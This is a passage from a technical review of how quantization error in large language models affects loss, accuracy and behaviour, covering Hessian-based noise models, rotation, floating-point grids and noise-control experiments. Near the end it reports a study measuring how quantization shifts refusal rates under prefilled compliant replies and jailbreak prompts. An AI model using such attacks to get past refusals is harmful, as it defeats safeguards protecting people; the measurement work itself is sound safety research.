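The square law holds to within about 10% at 5 and 6 bits, and to the precision of the reported figures at 7 and 8. But these models were quantized with GPTQ, which deliberately shapes its errors. So the law holds for non-random errors, as long as their pattern relative to the steep directions stays about the same as they shrink. The results confirm that the damage is quadratic in the size of the error, but not that its coefficient is the noise model's ½tr(H).

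At lower bit widths, the perplexity penalty grows faster than the law predicts. On Llama 3.1 8B with two-dimensional grids, going from 4.26 to 3.25 bits raised the penalty from 0.301 to 1.503, a factor of 5, although removing one bit should raise the squared error by a factor of only about 4. Part of the excess arises because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, but the increase in loss also grew by a factor of 4.5.

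The square law also explains why a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit layers is a poor substitute for 6 bits everywhere. About half the weights would still be at 4 bits, so roughly half the 4-bit damage would remain, whereas 6 bits everywhere would leave about an eighteenth of it. At an average of 6 bits, Helcig and colleagues found a KL divergence of 0.0126 for the best such mixture under the linear estimates. Allowing layers to use 5, 6 or 7 bits as well reduced it to 0.0025.

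### Is the Hessian really that simple?

Malinovskii and colleagues themselves describe GPTQ as a significant improvement on RTN. GPTQ could not improve on RTN if every layer's Hessian were a multiple of the identity. Every direction would then be equally steep, so errors of the same size would always do the same damage. Because RTN already minimises the size of every error on a fixed grid, GPTQ's adjustments could only increase the damage.

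They state the theorem for an "arbitrary" quantizer, which includes data-aware methods such as GPTQ, though they also write that it has "no direct bearing" on those methods. If their Hessian assumption were accurate for every direction, the theorem would wrongly predict that GPTQ does more damage than RTN.

Their direct evidence for the assumption is limited. Even in the small model OPT-125M, a single attention matrix has 589,824 weights, so its Hessian has about 350 billion entries. They therefore computed the Hessian for small samples of weights and found that the diagonal entries dominated. However, many small off-diagonal entries can together matter more than the large diagonal ones. For example, a Hessian for 10,000 weights with 1 in every diagonal position and 0.01 everywhere else would look almost perfectly diagonal in a picture. But errors that all had the same sign would do about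 101 times as much damage as errors of the same size with random signs.

The formula can do without the assumption if the errors point in a random direction. Suppose that a layer has d_l weights and its error vector is equally likely to point any way. Then, for any Hessian, the average of eᵀHe is the squared length of e times tr(H_l)/d_l, where H_l is the layer's own block of the Hessian. This gives

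α_l = ‖W_l‖² tr(H_l) / (2d_l).

Terms linking two layers also average to zero if the layers' errors are independent. The formula then holds without a special Hessian, as long as the errors behave like noise. Injecting Gaussian noise therefore gives a meaningful α_l even when the Hessian is far from a multiple of the identity. It remains uncertain whether a given quantizer's errors reduce accuracy as much as that noise does.

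Random rotation brings a quantizer closer to this condition. If the rotation is completely random, the part of the error at right angles to the original weight vector is equally likely to point in any of the perpendicular directions. The error can still have a systematic part along the weight vector, such as the slight shrinkage that Lloyd–Max grids cause. Malinovskii and colleagues use a faster, structured rotation that only approximates full randomness.

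Plain RTN is deterministic, but it may still do about as much damage as the average random error if nearly all random errors do similar damage. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of the quadratic term divided by its mean is √(2/k), where k = tr(H)²/tr(H²) is roughly the number of directions that share the curvature. With k = 200, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean. In the two-weight model, k is only 1.02 and the standard deviation is 1.4 times the mean. The average therefore predicts RTN's damage well if many directions share the curvature and RTN's errors do not fall disproportionately along the steep ones.

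### Do the layers' errors simply add up?

The linear formula also treats the damage from different layers as separate. But an error in one layer might make another layer's error more harmful, or partly cancel it. Helcig and colleagues compared the linear estimates with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

To find the Shapley values for 4 bits, they start with every group of layers at the highest bit width and switch the groups to 4 bits one at a time, in random order. Because the change in output at each switch depends on which groups have already switched, they average each group's changes over many random orders to get its Shapley value. They repeat this for each bit width, then use either these values or the linear estimates to distribute a fixed budget of bits.

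The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offset grids and 4 to 8 bits per layer. Overlap is the share of next-token probability that the quantized and original models have in common, so higher is better.

| Average bits | KL, linear | KL, Shapley | Overlap, linear | Overlap, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.0171 | 0.0177 | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| 5.5 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 98.8% | 99.1% |
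| 6.0 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| 6.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 7.0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Helcig and colleagues conclude that Shapley estimates do better than linear estimates between 5.5 and 6.5 bits. The overlap figures support this at 5.5 and 6.0 bits but not at 6.5, and the KL divergence is lower with linear estimates at all three sizes. When each layer could have only 4 or 8 bits, Shapley estimates gave a lower KL divergence at averages from 5.5 to 7.0 bits, but by at most 7%. They also take 10 to 100 times as much computation, about 15 hours on one A6000 graphics card for an 8-billion-parameter model.

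Interactions between layers thus seem to matter little for choosing bit widths in this range. However, the comparison is not a clean test of additivity, because the Shapley procedure also differs from the linear one in using real quantized weights instead of artificial noise. Two estimates can also rank the layers alike and still be wrong about the total damage. Helcig and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the total KL divergence predicted from the Shapley values by a correction factor obtained from one measured model.

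### From loss to accuracy

Helcig and colleagues examined how accuracy depends on KL divergence by adding uniform noise to the weights of six models, in proportion to the standard deviation of each weight matrix. At each noise level they measured the KL divergence and the scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and retrieval. Accuracy stayed at its original level while the KL divergence was below 0.01 and then declined, earliest in mathematics and coding. For small divergences they use the approximation

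quantized accuracy / original accuracy ≈ 1 − c · KL,

with a constant c that they fit to each model from a single measurement. Combined with the square law, this makes the relative loss of accuracy proportional to the variance of the error.

Their results for QTIP, a more elaborate quantizer, show that the formula is only approximate. At 4 bits on Llama-3.1-8B, QTIP had a KL divergence of 0.0172 and kept 97.9% of the original accuracy, which implies that c is about 1.2. At 3 bits the divergence was 0.0510, so the formula predicts 93.9%, but the model kept 96.0%. Helcig and colleagues advise against fitting c at 3 bits, where they no longer expect a linear relationship. With c at 1.2, a model with a divergence of 0.01 would lose about 1% of its original accuracy. Scores vary by about that much between runs of the same unquantized model with random sampling, which may be why accuracy appears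 flat below 0.01.

Benchmark scores can rank two quantized models in the wrong order. On Llama-3.3-70B at 4 bits, QTIP kept 99.9% of the accuracy with a divergence of 0.0244, while YAQA kept 99.5% with a smaller divergence of 0.0150. For differences this small, the noise model predicts changes in a language model's probabilities much better than changes in its test scores.

### Training changes the price of noise

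The trace of the Hessian depends on how the model was trained, so two models of the same design can lose different amounts of accuracy from the same noise. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run so that the final learning rate could not explain any difference. Then they added Gaussian noise of fixed size to the weights.

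The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity. At first, further training still improved the noisy model despite this growing sensitivity, but beyond some point it made the model worse. That point came earlier when the noise was larger. The loss must have become even more sensitive to noise than the perplexity figures suggest, because a given rise in loss adds fewer points of perplexity when the starting perplexity is lower.

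The experiment only approximates quantization, because its noise had a fixed absolute size, whereas a quantizer's step is proportional to the largest weight in a group. If weights grow during training, the quantization error grows with them. Springer and colleagues ran this noise test only on very small models.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) offers two possible reasons for the growing sensitivity, in an appendix labelled speculative. One is that the loss may keep getting steeper during training, on average as well as in its steepest direction. The other is that features learned late may depend on features learned early, so noise in the early ones would damage both.

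If curvature is the cause, training for lower curvature should reduce the accuracy lost to quantization. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. With small batches, SAM is thought to reduce the trace of the Hessian, which determines how much a given amount of noise raises the loss on average. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, either with SAM or with the standard optimizer. After quantization to 4-bit NF4, the SAM version lost 40% less of its benchmark performance. SAM also made their smaller models more resistant to Gaussian noise in the weights.

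Averaging checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) is another way to reduce curvature. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, trained OPT models from scratch and averaged the last ten checkpoints, which they had saved 500 steps apart. They compared this with keeping the learning rate constant and with lowering it towards zero. For the 125-million-parameter model, they measured both the validation perplexity before quantization and the trace of the Hessian:

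| Training method | Perplexity | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged checkpoints | 31.79 | 1,385 |
| Constant learning rate | 35.58 | 1,605 |
| Learning rate lowered to 1% of its peak | 31.31 | 1,859 |

Without noise, the averaged model has a slightly higher loss than the model with the lowered learning rate. But its Hessian trace is 25% smaller, so the same noise should raise its loss by 25% less. By the formula ½σ² tr(H), the averaged model should have the lower loss once the noise standard deviation exceeds about 0.008 per weight.

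Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in how to weight the checkpoints. An equal average suppresses random fluctuations best, but it gives more weight to older, less-trained checkpoints. At all three model sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, averages that favoured recent checkpoints had lower perplexity after quantization to 4 bits with GPTQ or AWQ, but more equal averages did better at 2 bits. In their theory, the quantization penalty is proportional to 1/(2^b − 1)², so it is 25 times as large at 2 bits as at 4, which makes resistance to noise more important.

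That theory models a simplified GPTQ with randomised rounding and a single scale, whereas the experiments used ordinary GPTQ and AWQ. The theory also predicts errors in the layers' outputs rather than the loss. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaging gave a lower mean perplexity across 2, 3 and 4 bits than lowering the learning rate did, with the largest advantage at 2 bits.

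## Does the shape of the error matter, or only its size?

Under the formula ½σ² tr(H), uniform, Gaussian and two-valued errors with the same variance do the same average damage. But the formula assumes that the error variance is the same for every value. Floating-point grids violate this assumption because larger values get larger errors, and clipping violates it because a few outliers get very large errors. The shape of the error histogram might therefore be unimportant, even if it matters a great deal which values the errors fall on.

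### What the errors look like in real models

Within one group on an integer grid, the errors are close to uniform, as the classical theory predicts. But each group has its own step size, so the errors of a whole model are a mixture of uniform distributions with different widths. All of these distributions include errors near zero, but only the widest include large ones, so the mixture has a bell-like shape. *All-in-One* (2026), a security paper, found that Gaussian curves closely fit the weight errors of four 4-bit quantizers: GPTQ, NF4, FP4 and Q4_K_M, a format for running models on personal computers.

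Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, helps to explain this. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, as Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues (2025) explain in *KurTail*. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and a uniform one 1.8. For a mixture of uniform errors with different steps it is

1.8 · E[Δ⁴] / E[Δ²]².

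If every group of 64 weights came from the same normal distribution, the quantization steps would vary so little that the pooled errors would have a kurtosis of only about 2.0, close to the 1.8 of a uniform distribution. The step sizes must vary more than this for the pooled errors to look bell-shaped. *All-in-One* reports that the RMS weight in Llama-3.1-8B is 3.9 times as large in one layer as in another. Mixing equal numbers of uniform errors from two step sizes with that ratio gives a kurtosis of 3.2, close to the normal distribution's 3. The errors across a whole model can therefore look Gaussian even if they are uniform within every group.

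On floating-point grids, the error depends on the value being rounded. *WUSH* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) models it as that value times a random factor, and models the error on an integer grid as the largest value in the group times a random factor. The 4-bit float E2M1 fits the floating-point model only roughly. Its step is 0.5 up to 2, then 1 up to 4, then 2 up to 6. Between 1 and 6, the relative error is at most 20%, reached at 1.25, 2.5 and 5. Below 1 the step stays at 0.5, so the error can be as large as the value.

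Proportional error is easier to see at 8 bits. Chen and colleagues compared integer and floating-point formats and found that the SNR of MXFP8, an 8-bit float with three mantissa bits, stayed near 31.5 dB for almost all tensors, compared with a theoretical value of 31.9 dB. When every error is proportional to its value, the ratio of signal energy to error energy stays the same, whereas an integer grid's SNR falls as outliers stretch the step.

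Clipping adds a long tail to the error distribution. In *QWHA*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined a 4-bit version of LLaMA-3.2-3B and found that most weight errors were within half a step of zero, but errors were much larger for outliers outside the quantizer's range. They also found that, in one attention matrix, output channels with large weights tended to have large errors. So error size can correlate with weight size across a matrix even when the two are unrelated within each group.

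### Heavy tails, and what rotation does to them

The weights themselves have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026) measured the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of seven types of weight matrix in five Qwen2.5 models and found values from +0.7 to +6.1. They also measured it after a Hadamard rotation, which mixes the weights within each block. The table gives the average for each model.

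| Model | Excess kurtosis, original | Excess kurtosis, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.18 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.07 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.48 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.10 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.07 | 0.61 |

These figures are compatible with the finding behind NF4 that most individual neurons in LLaMA pass a normality test, because normal rows with different spreads form a heavy-tailed matrix. If half the rows have twice the spread of the others, the excess kurtosis is +1.1.

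*Learning from Students* (2024) adapts the grid to heavy tails by building it from the quantiles of Student's t-distribution instead of the normal distribution. The t-distribution's degrees of freedom determine how heavy its tails are. With infinitely many, the grid becomes NF4, but accuracy was highest at about 5 degrees of freedom. That corresponds to an excess kurtosis of 6, at the upper end of the Qwen range.

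A Hadamard matrix contains only +1 and −1, and its rows are at right angles to one another. Multiplying a vector of d weights by this matrix and dividing by √d replaces each weight with a sum of all d weights, with signs that differ from one sum to the next. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent terms are nearly normal, so the rotated weights are too. If the activations are rotated the same way, the layer's output before quantization stays the same.

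For d independent weights with the same distribution, rotation would divide the excess kurtosis by d. In the Qwen models, it fell only by a factor of two to five, probably because rotation within a block cannot even out differences in spread between blocks.

Rotation turns the four weights from the hand-worked example, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, into 0.265, 0.555, 0.105 and 0.475. The largest value falls from 0.70 to 0.555, so the 4-bit integer step falls from 0.100 to 0.079. After rounding and rotating back, the errors are −0.026, −0.027, −0.001 and 0.000. The squared errors sum to 0.0014, about half the original 0.0029. But the weight 0.70, which had no error before, now has an error of −0.026.

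This loss of precision for the largest value is systematic. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed values, rotation spreads the squared error evenly, so the value that was originally the largest has the same expected squared error as any other.

Activations benefit more reliably from the smaller maximum, because their outliers are more extreme. In Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that a random Hadamard rotation lowered the largest activation in more than 99% of tokens. They also trained a rotation to bring the kurtosis close to 1.8, the value for a uniform distribution, since evenly spread values suit evenly spaced levels. The trained rotation gave a lower maximum than the random one in about 63% of tokens.

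### The experiment by Gong and colleagues

In March 2024, Gong and colleagues published an experiment on both aspects of shape, the histogram and the dependence on the value. They used BLOOM models with 560 million and 3 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Instead of using real W8A8 quantization, they added artificial noise to both weights and activations, scaled in each matrix to have the same total squared error as real quantization. They ran each test with four random seeds and measured accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

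Three kinds of noise did not depend on the value x: Gaussian noise, uniform noise, and noise of constant size with random signs. Two other kinds did, one with size proportional to |x| and the other with size proportional to 1/(|x| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Gaussian, uniform and random-sign noise gave about the same accuracy in every model, as the second-order formula predicts. Noise that was larger on larger values hurt performance least in all four models, while noise that was largest on small values almost completely destroyed it. Gong and colleagues conclude that large weights and activations are more robust to error than small ones.

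As an artificial example, suppose that one activation in a thousand is around 100 in size and the rest are around 1, with random signs. An 8-bit integer grid then has a step of 100/127, or about 0.79. The table compares the grid's error with other kinds of error in the experiments.

| Kind of error | RMS error on values near 1 | RMS error on values near 100 | Mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
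| Integer rounding, or noise that ignores the value | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.052 |
| Matched noise proportional to the value | 0.07 | 6.9 | 0.052 |
| Rounding on a cube-root grid | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.0015 |
| Clipping at three standard deviations | 0 | 90 | 8.1 |

The first two rows have the same total squared error, but proportional noise puts 91% of it on the outliers and leaves ordinary values with an eleventh of the squared error they have in the other row. The experiment found proportional noise less damaging, so in these models a given squared error seems to do less harm on a large value than on a small one.

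The disastrous result for the opposite kind of noise is less relevant to real quantizers. If ε is 1% of the standard deviation, the 4% of normally distributed values closest to zero receive about 84% of the noise energy. An exact zero gets noise 11 times as large as the average, which can turn it into a new outlier. Symmetric RTN cannot do this, because its error on a small value is never larger than the value itself.

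### Do large values really tolerate more error?

In the two LLaMA models, artificial noise lowered accuracy far more than real quantization with the same squared error. Real W8A8 quantization lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's Lambada accuracy only from 88.6% to 86.0%. In the BLOOM models, noise and real quantization lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Gong and colleagues do not explain why the two model families differ.

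Noise with the right size and a uniform histogram was a poor substitute for LLaMA's real error. One possible reason is that the real error of a small value cannot exceed the value itself, but the noise has no such limit. Another is that matching the error's total energy over a whole matrix ignores differences within it. If some rows or tokens had larger steps than others, spreading the noise evenly would have moved error from large values to small ones.

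The experiment also changed weights and activations together, so it cannot show which of them tolerates error on large values. Other results in the same paper suggest that activations matter more. Rounding only the weights of OPT-66B to 4 bits raised its perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, from 9.57 to 10.25. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits raised it to 4,931. The weights were more precise in the second case, so rounding the activations must have caused the much larger increase.

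A weight's magnitude alone is a poor guide to its sensitivity. *pQuant* (2026) explains that a weight is sensitive if it lies far from a quantization level or often multiplies large activations. Even a large rounding error may do little harm if changes to other weights can compensate for it. But *ScaleBITS* (2026) cites evidence that removing a single weight can severely disrupt a model. A rule that large values are robust can therefore hold on average but fail for the most important weights.

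Gong and colleagues themselves found a limit to the rule when they tested clipping. They capped values at 3, 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean. Even the lowest cap changed fewer than 0.1% of values on average, but clipping did considerably more damage than the ordinary noise, especially in LLaMA models. They attribute this to the importance of extreme values.

The two findings are easier to reconcile once the sizes of the errors are compared. In the example, clipping reduces an outlier from 100 to about 10, and clipping's mean square error is more than 150 times that of integer rounding. Clipping also always moves the outlier towards zero, whereas random noise can move it either way. The clipping test therefore changes the size, direction and location of the error at once. It shows that a large enough error in large values reduces accuracy, but not whether large values are more sensitive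 than other values to an error of the same size.

### The cube-root quantizer

Gong and colleagues used their result to build a quantizer that takes the cube root of every value, rounds it to an evenly spaced grid, and cubes the rounded number. The cube root stretches the region near zero, so the quantization levels there are close together. The spacing near a value x is proportional to |x|^(2/3), so it grows more slowly than |x|.

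In the artificial example, values near 1 have a step of about 0.11 instead of 0.79, and values near 100 have a step of about 2.4. The outliers' absolute error is larger than before, but their relative error is still smaller than that of ordinary values.

For W8A8, the new grid removed most of the damage:

| Model and test | Unquantized perplexity | Uniform grid | Cube-root grid |
|---|---|---|---|
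| LLaMA-7B, C4 | 7.67 | 20.05 | 7.68 |
| LLaMA-7B, WikiText-2 | 19.70 | 100.81 | 22.28 |
| OPT-66B, C4 | 9.57 | 4,931 | 10.21 |

The quantizer works, but the improvement is weak evidence that the shape of the error matters when its size is fixed. With outliers like those in the example, a cube-root grid's mean square error is 1/35 of an integer grid's, so the cube-root grid could do much less damage even if all values were equally sensitive.

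With 4-bit weights and unquantized activations, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On C4, the cube-root grid lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 9.12 to 8.23, better than GPTQ's 8.48 but worse than AWQ's 8.03. On WikiText-2, it raised LLaMA-13B's perplexity from 14.98 to 15.55.

Weights have fewer extreme outliers, so wide spacing far from zero helps less. For normally distributed weights on a symmetric 4-bit grid, the cube root reduces the mean square error only if the largest weight is more than about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. In a row of 4,096 normally distributed weights, the largest is typically only 3.7 standard deviations from zero, but rows with heavier tails can easily exceed that.

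### Integer and floating-point grids

Floating-point and NF4 grids leave wider gaps between large values than between small ones. If large values generally tolerate more error, these grids should do less damage than an integer grid with the same squared error. Chen and colleagues made a broad comparison but did not match the error sizes. They quantized both weights and activations in 12 Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and measured the KL divergence from the original models on WikiText-2. They measured the SNR separately, on tensors from Llama-3.1-8B that included gradients.

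| Formats compared | Rotation | SNR, integer | SNR, float | Models where integer had the lower KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, blocks of 32 | No | 40.35 dB | 31.50 dB | 12 of 12 |
| 4-bit, blocks of 16 | No | 20.55 dB | 20.60 dB | 0 of 12 |
| 4-bit, blocks of 16 | Yes | 21.65 dB | 20.35 dB | 12 of 12 |

At 8 bits, the integer format's error has less than a seventh of the energy of the float format's error. Any advantage the float format gained from having its larger errors on large values was too small to make up for that. With rotation at 4 bits, the integer format's error energy is only about a quarter lower, and the integer format still did less damage in every model. But rotation removes most outliers, so there are fewer large values to take the float format's larger errors.

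In the middle row, the float did better in all 12 models, although the two formats have almost the same average SNR and the integer format had the higher SNR in 64.3% of the tensors. Differences in error size could explain this result without any effect of shape, because averaging decibels understates the largest errors. Two tensors at 20 dB have an average error energy of 1%, while one at 15 dB and one at 25 dB have an average of 1.7%. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the result to blocks with large outliers, which produce more worst-case errors on the integer grid.

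Chen and colleagues calculated that the 4-bit integer grid is the better choice when a block's crest factor (its largest value divided by its RMS value) is below 2.39, but the threshold must be somewhat lower. They approximated the largest integer code as 8. *MixFP4* (2026) repeats the derivation with the exact value, 7, which raises the predicted integer error by 31%.

### Errors near the top of the float grid

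Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Four Over Six*, investigated which values cause the performance loss in NVFP4, using Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the scale factors in high precision made little difference, but keeping the values in high precision fully restored the model's performance. They then quantized only the values up to a limit, which they raised step by step. Perplexity rose steadily until the limit passed 4 and then much faster, mainly because of values around 5. The float grid has no level between 4 and 6, so rounding can change these values by as much as 1.

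This is consistent with large values tolerating more error, but it shows that the tolerance is limited. After rotation, the median crest factor in blocks of 16 is 2.1. For roughly normal values in such a block, about 12% of those below the maximum fall between 4 and 6 on the float's scale, yet they account for about half of the squared error. One would therefore expect damage to rise steeply around 5 if all values were equally sensitive.

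The same calculation predicts an SNR of 20.4 dB for the float grid and 21.5 dB for the integer grid, close to the 20.35 and 21.65 dB measured after rotation. *OCGQuant* (2026) builds on the finding about large values by changing which channels share a block, and therefore a scale.

Rotation can make this problem worse. A block's largest value normally lands on the top level with almost no error, but rotation spreads error onto it. Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues measured the squared output error of seven linear layers in one transformer block of Qwen3-8B, with 4-bit weights and activations. With NVFP4, a Hadamard rotation raised the error in all seven layers, for example from 4.23 to 5.60 thousandths in the query layer. With 4-bit integers, it lowered the error in all seven, for example from 170 to 5.57 thousandths in the query layer. Their integer quantizer used a clipping range chosen for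 normally distributed data, so clipped outliers may account for part of the large error before rotation.

The effect on the whole model was smaller. With round-to-nearest NVFP4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 74.73% on four benchmarks without rotation and 74.05% with it. In MXFP4, which uses blocks twice as large, rotation reduced the output error in all seven layers. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* predicts such a reversal as blocks get larger, but the two formats also differ in their scales.

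Cook and colleagues reduce the error on large values by sometimes mapping a block's maximum to 4 instead of 6. This spaces the levels more evenly and puts one at 75% of the maximum. For a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40, standard NVFP4 gives 9.75, 19.5, 26 and 39, while mapping the maximum to 4 represents all four values exactly. Mapping every block to 4 raised perplexity, so they quantize each block both ways and keep the version with the smaller mean square error.

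Choosing the option with the smaller mean square error in each block lowered WikiText-2 perplexity in five of six Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, perplexity fell from 8.43 to 8.30, compared with 7.54 for the unquantized model. But in Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 23.06 to 23.60 on WikiText-2 and from 65.54 to 66.32 on C4. Choosing by the largest single error instead gave worse results than mean square error in most cases. Reducing the squared error block by block usually helps, but it does not guarantee a better model.

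## Does random noise of the same size do the same damage to the weights?

Gong and colleagues changed weights and activations together and found that artificial noise damaged two LLaMA models far more than real quantization error of the same size. Four studies from November 2026 added noise to the weights alone, and two of them also rearranged the real errors to find out which properties of the errors matter.

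### What each control removes

Each control replaces the quantization error E of a weight matrix W with a substitute that shares only some of E's properties.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise matched per tensor | Total squared error of the matrix | All other structure |
| Gaussian noise matched per row | Squared error of each row | Structure within rows |
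| Gaussian noise matched per group | Squared error of each group | Structure within groups |
| Real errors shuffled within each group | Every error value in the group | The link between an error and its weight |
| Signs reversed, W − E | The size of every error | The direction of the change |
| Error scaled, W + aE | The direction of the change (if a is positive) | The original size |

Matching noise per group rather than per tensor matters because quantization steps differ between groups. Per-tensor matching gives a group of small weights as much error as a group of large ones, while per-group matching follows the real step sizes. Shuffling the errors within a group preserves their sum. If all the activations in a group were equal, shuffling would not change the group's contribution to the output, so it cannot remove an effect that depends only on the sum.

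The reversed and scaled errors are easiest to interpret with the expansion used earlier for the loss. It applies to any smooth measure M of a model's behaviour, such as its average loss or its probability of refusing a request:

M(W + aE) − M(W) ≈ a·gᵀE + ½a²·EᵀHE.

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of M. The real error has a = 1 and the reversed error has a = −1, so half the difference between their effects is the linear term and half the sum is the quadratic term.

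With random noise, the linear term averages to zero over many draws, but in any single draw it can be large and have either sign. It should have little effect on the average loss, because long training makes the gradient of that loss small. Training does not make the gradient small for every specific behaviour, such as refusing certain requests or favouring the first option in a list. Noise could make such a behaviour more or less likely, and the average over many draws would then be a poor guide to any one quantized model.

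### Accuracy on multiple-choice questions

Khan and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. They showed each question with its four options in eight orders and took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. They matched the noise to the 4-bit RTN error group by group. The last column of the table gives the accuracy after averaging each option's probability over four orders.

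| Model | Weights | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Unquantized | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4-bit RTN | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Noise, draw 1 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Noise, draw 2 | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unquantized | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4-bit RTN | 61.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Noise, one draw | 50.0% | 57.0% |

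For the 0.6B model, rounding scored 3.4 points lower than the first noise draw, with a p-value below 0.001, but 1.7 points higher than the second. The first draw alone would have made rounding seem worse than noise. The p-value accounted for the choice of questions but not the choice of noise, so it showed only that the rounded weights performed differently from that one set of noisy weights. Two draws are still too few to estimate the average score over all possible draws precisely. The standard 95% interval for that average, calculated from two scores 5.2 points apart, runs from about 3% to 69%.

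The result for the 1.7B model is more convincing. Its score fell by 5.6 points with rounding and 17.4 with noise. Khan and colleagues tested a second random draw of the noise only on the ARC-Easy benchmark, where the two noisy models scored 68.3% and 68.1%, the rounded model 79.9% and the unquantized model 85.4%. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the gap between rounding and noise is much larger than the gap between the two draws, although two draws could agree by luck.

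They found no property of the weights that explains why noise was so much worse in one model but not the other. They also tested 3-bit error, but all the models then scored too close to the 25% expected from guessing for a useful comparison.

Much of the difference between the two draws in the smaller model came from a preference for particular answer letters. The 4-bit rounded model chose option A 78% of the time, regardless of which option was correct. Khan and colleagues measured such preferences by the total variation (half the summed absolute difference) between the model's choices and an even split among the four letters. The total variation was 0.15 for the unquantized model, 0.53 after rounding, and 0.15 and 0.37 with the two draws of noise.

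Averaging over four orders cancels this preference, because each option appears once in each position. The two noisy models then score within a point of each other, and 2.4 and 3.3 points below the rounded model. These gaps are about as large as the 95% margin of error on each score, roughly 2.6 points, so they could come from the choice of questions. For this model, adding noise therefore gave a fairly consistent estimate of how well the damaged model could still answer questions, but not of which letter it would favour.

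### Average loss in two chat models

Kaya ran the fullest set of controls, with six random draws for each of two chat models. Kaya mainly studied refusal but also measured how much each change to the weights raised the average loss on 200 replies the unquantized model had written to harmless prompts. The real quantization error came from 4-bit RTN with an offset grid and groups of 64 weights.

The refusal tests used two cases in which quantization had clearly changed behaviour:

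- Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct received 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. Another language model, acting as judge, rated 18.0% of its replies harmful before quantization and 24.2% after.
- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct received 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. It fulfilled 45.0% of them before quantization and 34.8% after.

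The table gives the change from the unquantized model for every control, with loss in nats per token and behaviour in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, loss | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, loss | Llama-3.2-3B, prompts fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | +0.144 | +6.2 | +0.038 | −10.3 |
| Reversed | +0.131 | −3.0 | +0.061 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, draw 1 | +0.166 | +2.7 | +0.067 | −7.3 |
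| Shuffled, draw 2 | +0.180 | −1.8 | +0.066 | −1.0 |
| Shuffled, draw 3 | +0.155 | +0.9 | +0.069 | −6.0 |
| Gaussian, draw 1 | +0.168 | +2.0 | +0.067 | +6.5 |
| Gaussian, draw 2 | +0.138 | +1.1 | +0.065 | +0.3 |
| Gaussian, draw 3 | +0.178 | −2.5 | +0.061 | +0.8 |
| Half size | +0.033 | +2.7 | +0.005 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +0.855 | +10.7 | +0.224 | −17.8 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the noise model predicts the average loss well. The six random draws raised the loss by 0.164 on average, 14% more than the real error did, and the increase from the real error falls within their range. In Llama-3.2-3B, the draws varied little, but all of them overestimated the increase. They raised the loss by 0.066 on average, 73% more than the real error did, and even the smallest increase was 60% larger than the real one.

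Reversing the error gives some idea of why. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the difference between the effects of the real and reversed errors on loss is about −0.012, so the real error moved the weights in a direction that slightly lowered this loss. The quadratic part is 0.050, which is still below all six random draws. The real error therefore also seems to have been smaller along some of the steeper directions, though Kaya's controls do not show which ones.

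This, together with the results for Qwen3-1.7B and the LLaMA models that Gong and colleagues tested, suggests that matched noise tends to overstate the average damage from simple weight rounding. With activations, matched noise can understate the damage. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that matched noise caused only 59% of the real error's damage to retrieval in Llama-3.2-3B, even after rotation.

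### Refusal

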